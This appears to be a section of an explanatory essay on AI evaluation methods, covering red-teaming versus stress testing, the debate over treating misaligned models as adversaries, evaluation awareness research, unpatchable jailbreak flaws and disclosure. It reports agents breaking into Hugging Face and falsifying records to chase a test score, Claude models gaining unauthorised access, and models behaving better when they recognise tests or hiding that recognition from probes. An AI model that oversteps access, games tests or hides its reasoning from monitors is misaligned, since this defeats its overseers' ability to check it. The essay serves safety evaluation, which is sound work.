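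An evaluator should therefore list the harms first and write threat models only for those that involve an attacker. For the weapons chatbot, part of the list might look like this.

| Hazard | Attacker needed? | What to estimate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone obtains usable instructions for a weapon | Yes | The cost of a successful attack | Adaptive red-teaming |
| Someone who has inhaled chemical fumes asks for help, and the probe flags the question | No | The share of such questions that the chatbot refuses | Realistic emergency questions |
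| A student gets wrong advice about storing acids | No | The error rate on ordinary questions | Chemists check the answers |
| A software update switches the probe off | No | How long the fault goes unnoticed | Switch the probe off in a copy of the system and time the alarm |

The second hazard comes from the safeguard itself, and even the best weapons red team would not find it. Tests for hazards that involve no attacker resemble what engineers call stress testing, which looks for unusual inputs that make a system fail. Khlaaf thinks much of what AI companies call red-teaming should be called stress testing.

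### Whether a misaligned model is an adversary

A *misaligned* model, one with aims its developers did not intend, is harder to place in such a list. Testers should treat it as an attacker if it would search for ways around safeguards as a hacker does, but stress testing may be enough if it only makes mistakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made one of the best-known arguments for treating AI as a security problem. His *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) describes two ways to protect a file of users' passwords. Someone with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief stealing the file and guards it more carefully. Someone with a security mindset stores only scrambled versions of the passwords, so that a thief who gets the file learns little. The argument that this second design is safe doesn't assume the file will stay secret, so it is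 shorter and has fewer steps that could be wrong.

The essay follows on from Yudkowsky's earlier argument that a capable AI system puts the same kind of pressure on its designers' assumptions as an attacker does, even if it isn't hostile. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a loophole in the designers' instructions and scores higher than any honest plan. A system that considers ten random plans will almost never come across such a plan. One that considers ten million will find at least one with probability

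$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{10^7} \approx 0.99995,$$

and will choose it because it has the highest score. A flaw too rare for testers to notice can thus become the system's normal behaviour once it searches hard enough.

The machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this view in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They point out that developers can read and change every number in a network, run it in as many simulated situations as they like, and train it out of bad behaviour, none of which is possible with a hacker. They also argue that jailbreaks don't show models are hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way for a user to control a model.

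Pope had objected to the security mindset more directly earlier that year, in a reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. He argued that computer security is hard largely because intelligent opponents look for flaws, but that a model becomes such an opponent only if its training has already gone wrong. He also argued that neural networks often keep working when researchers rearrange their parts, whereas a small error can break an ordinary program, so intuitions about fragile software may not apply.

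Developers can read every weight without knowing what the weights do, which weakens the argument from access. Pope's point about opponents is stronger. Yudkowsky partly shares it, and has written that developers should never build a system that tries to harm them and then rely on stopping it. Both sides agree that a well-trained model wouldn't be an adversary, but they differ on how likely developers are to produce one.

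The comparison with insider threats, which Sinha and colleagues also draw, offers a way to work without settling this. A bank doesn't assume that a new clerk is a thief, but it limits what the clerk can open, keeps records and requires a second signature on large payments. These measures catch honest mistakes as well as theft. The comparison is imperfect because clerks differ from one another, while two copies of a model may make the same bad decision, so a second copy's approval adds little. On the other hand, developers can test how a model might misbehave by running many copies of it in simulations, which a bank can't do with a clerk.

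The incidents of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified records while pursuing a test score, which fits Yudkowsky's argument that a determined search can do harm without hostility. But the published findings don't show that the agents had a lasting aim against OpenAI, and at least one agent refused to take part. Belrose and Pope could also say that OpenAI had put these agents in a hacking test and could correct them with further training.

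Anthropic has assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found three by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. If each of the three came from a single transcript, the rate was about one in 47,000. That low rate is reassuring, but a test of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of including a case. The scan also missed some transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident while gathering material for METR. Developers with access to everything a model does can still miss incidents if they don't search the right transcripts.

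Evaluators can decide whether to assume the model is adversarial based on the claim they are testing. They should assume it when testing a sandbox, because the sandbox has to hold whatever the model tries to do. If the claim is about the model's own aims, that assumption would decide the answer in advance, so they should look for evidence on both sides, including times when the model could easily have misbehaved and didn't.

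They also need to ask how well a bad test result predicts the model's behaviour in real use. In its case studies of misbehaving agents, Anthropic says this depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise outside the test, and whether the model would then behave the same way.

### When the model recognises the test

A lock works the same way whether a locksmith or a burglar is picking it, but some products behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

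By 2025, researchers had good evidence of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reported that probes could use the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts. The probes also correctly classified current safety tests, which suggests that these tests already looked artificial to the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reported that, more recently, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

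Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) uses results from the UK AI Security Institute to show how misleading this measure can be.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |
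| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The first row alone suggests that the newer model was less aware of tests, but the second suggests that it was more aware. The second measure is also imperfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that questioning the model afterwards lets it combine clues it hadn't combined while answering, and relies on it to reply honestly.

Anthropic used its natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, to look for awareness of being tested that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't mention. It applied the autoencoder at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, it never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 26 per cent on SWE-bench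 Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions during coding. The rate in real conversations was below 1 per cent.

The counting rule could overstate awareness. If each description had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 22 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. The low rate in real conversations makes such frequent errors unlikely. The measure also moved in the expected direction when the researchers strengthened or weakened an internal signal associated with being tested. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same for all 11.

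However, on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the tool found less awareness than the model openly stated, partly because 50 points can easily miss a short remark in a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested.

Detecting awareness in a single conversation is harder still. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the sign appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers. The reasoning referred to a test question in 17 per cent, compared with 34.5 per cent in the original model. They then tried ten probes, activation oracles and 22 versions of a tool called the Jacobian Lens, but none reliably predicted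 the sign from the model's activations.

The experiment didn't test natural language autoencoders, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's. The sign is also an imperfect label, since it appeared on only 5 per cent of requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, but on 14.8 per cent of conversations with real users. The model seems to have recognised exam questions much better than safety tests. Still, the experiment shows that developers can make a model mention tests less often while it still recognises them. Developers should therefore be careful not to train those mentions away, because that would remove useful evidence.

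Some apparent awareness of being tested may only be recognition of a format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to tell test transcripts from real ones. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best model scored 0.714 and people scored 0.819. When the researchers put real requests into benchmark format and test requests into casual language, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

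### What awareness does to the results

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link stated awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal signal of being tested changed how often it complied with harmful requests. Anthropic similarly found that suppressing such signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased misaligned behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, adds that these signals had become stronger during the model's alignment training, so that training may have partly taught the model to recognise artificial situations.

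Other studies have found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1 per cent in how often they complied. Nayan and colleagues sent the same harmful requests to 35 models with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0 per cent of the original requests, 13.2 per cent when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2 per cent when it said the situation was real. The models were about as careful when told the situation was real as when told they would be graded, so they weren't simply behaving better for an examiner.

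A simple formula shows how much awareness could matter. If a model recognises a share $a$ of tests, the misbehaviour rate that testers measure is

$$m = a\,m_{\text{aware}} + (1-a)\,m_{\text{unaware}}.$$

Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, so that $m_{\text{aware}} = 0$, and testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. If $a$ is 45.5 per cent, the rate in unrecognised tests is about 1.8 per cent. If $a$ is 98 per cent, that rate is 50 per cent. Moderate awareness therefore needn't ruin a test, but near-total awareness makes the result almost worthless. The formula also uses a single value of $a$ for all tests, whereas a model may find it easiest to recognise the dramatic scenarios that testers use to look for the worst behaviour.

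The closest equivalent to an unannounced red-team exercise is a more realistic test. In experiments with open models, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task mattered more than the realism of the scenario. Before adding realistic company names and e-mails, a test designer should therefore ask whether anybody would give the model this task. Removing instructions that encouraged the model to reflect on its own thinking also eliminated its awareness of being evaluated.

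Realistic tests may not be enough as models improve. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 risk report that it now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts, but also plans to keep arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring after release. Volkswagen's emissions cheating is a good precedent, since researchers exposed it by measuring exhaust on the road. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, written for policymakers, also recommends stronger safeguards after release, outside access to models, and reasoning that people can read.

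Evaluators should report the model's awareness of being tested next to every behavioural result, measure it in at least two ways, and not count good behaviour as a pass when the model recognised the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) advises reporting different kinds of awareness separately because they affect behaviour differently. Bad behaviour is still informative when the model recognised the test. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. Kumari notes that OpenAI doesn't explicitly conclude that the agents knew they were being tested, but if they did, knowing didn't stop them from breaking in.

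### Flaws that nobody can patch

Penetration testers usually expect a system's owner to fix what they find. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can often fix a software vulnerability with a small change to the code. Many AI flaws have no such fix, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Developers can train a model to refuse a particular jailbreak, but a reworded version may still succeed.

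Sinha and colleagues reply that computer security has unpatchable flaws too. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. *Spectre* attacks use the traces of these guesses to read secret data, and nobody has a general fix that keeps the processors fast. Networks use the internet's *Border Gateway Protocol* to tell each other where to send traffic. It was designed without a way to verify those announcements and is too widely used to replace. In both cases, engineers block particular attacks where they can, make others harder and add further layers of defence.

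Security methods can still be useful when a flaw can't be patched, but AI flaws may be harder to manage than flaws like Spectre. Someone exploiting Spectre normally has to run their own code on the victim's processor, whereas a jailbreak may need only a few sentences that a novice can copy. Engineers also understand how Spectre works, while nobody fully understands why a given jailbreak succeeds. Sinha and colleagues see one advantage for AI, since the world doesn't yet depend on insecure AI designs as it depends on the routing protocol. Companies can still choose designs that stay safe when the model fails. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' e-mails could need a person's approval before sending out any files.

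Unpatchable flaws also complicate disclosure, because testers have less reason to keep a flaw private if no fix is coming. Sinha and colleagues recommend borrowing a distinction from two public catalogues of software flaws, one of which lists general types of weakness and the other vulnerabilities in particular products. For example, the fact that text hidden in a document can redirect an AI assistant is a type of weakness, while the exact text that redirects one company's assistant is a particular vulnerability.

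Testers could use the distinction to decide what to publish.

| What the testers found | What the developer can do | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bug in the filter's software | Patch it | Full details after the patch |
| One jailbreak for a hosted model | Block it and similar wordings | The working text to the developer, and a description to the public after a retest |
| A general weakness in many models | Limit what the models can reach | The type of weakness promptly, with working examples only for affected developers |
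| A weakness in a model with public weights | Warn users and change future models | The type of weakness and its likely effects, without a working example |

Early warning about a general weakness is useful even without a fix, because customers can decide not to connect the model to sensitive systems. But a warning also gives attackers ideas, so deciding whether to give one is harder when the weakness is new and easy to exploit. Calling a weakness "fixed" is misleading if the developer has blocked only one wording of the attack. It would be better for testers to report how much more time or money the next successful attack took.

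### No agreed definition of harm

When a penetration tester opens a payroll file, the company's access rules determine whether that was a breach. Chatbot testers often have no such rules, because people disagree about which answers are harmful and how much help an answer must give to count as a breach.

How a study defines compliance can change its conclusion. Nayan and colleagues tested how different introductions affect compliance with harmful requests, and scored the same responses in two ways. A keyword search found one statistically significant effect out of 140, while a language model acting as judge found 21. Telling the models that the situation was real reduced compliance by 5.8 percentage points according to the judge, but by only 0.6 according to the keyword search. A team that used only keywords could reasonably have concluded that the introduction hardly mattered.

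Khlaaf attributes part of the difficulty to general-purpose models having no defined conditions of use. Makers of self-driving cars specify an *operational design domain*, which describes where and when the car should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise approve particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general. A chatbot that anyone can use for anything could cause so many harms that Khlaaf considers a general assessment of its safety intractable. Khlaaf recommends assessing each intended use separately.

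"Unauthorised access" has no universal definition in security. Each organisation writes its own rules, and testers apply them. AI developers can do the same, and their testers should insist on a written policy before they start. But a company could pass its own test by writing a narrow policy, and the people its chatbot harms may never have agreed to that policy.

Khlaaf also warns against treating a system as safe because it does what its designers intended. A self-driving car's designers may require it to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement is that the car must not cross into a lane if this would force another driver travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve by more than 2 metres per second squared. A tester can check that requirement with instruments.

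A chatbot's developer can sometimes write a rule that is almost as precise. For example, it could forbid the model to give quantities or reaction conditions for making any substance on the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of the most dangerous chemicals. Two chemists would probably agree on most violations. But the rule would miss a new poison that isn't on the list, so the developer would still need a broader rule and experts to apply it.

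For harms such as flattery or political manipulation, no wording may produce agreement, and evaluators should then measure the disagreement. Suppose two trained graders each read 1,000 answers and call 100 of them harmful, but only 50 answers are on both lists. They agree on 900 of the 1,000 answers, which sounds impressive. But two graders who each marked 100 answers at random would agree on 820 on average. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

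$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no better than chance.

The harm rate in this example is 5 per cent if both graders must object and 15 per cent if one objection is enough. The evaluator should report both figures and describe the disputed answers. If the product is acceptable at 5 per cent but not at 15, someone with authority over the policy has to decide which of the disputed answers count as harm, because further attacks on the chatbot won't settle that.
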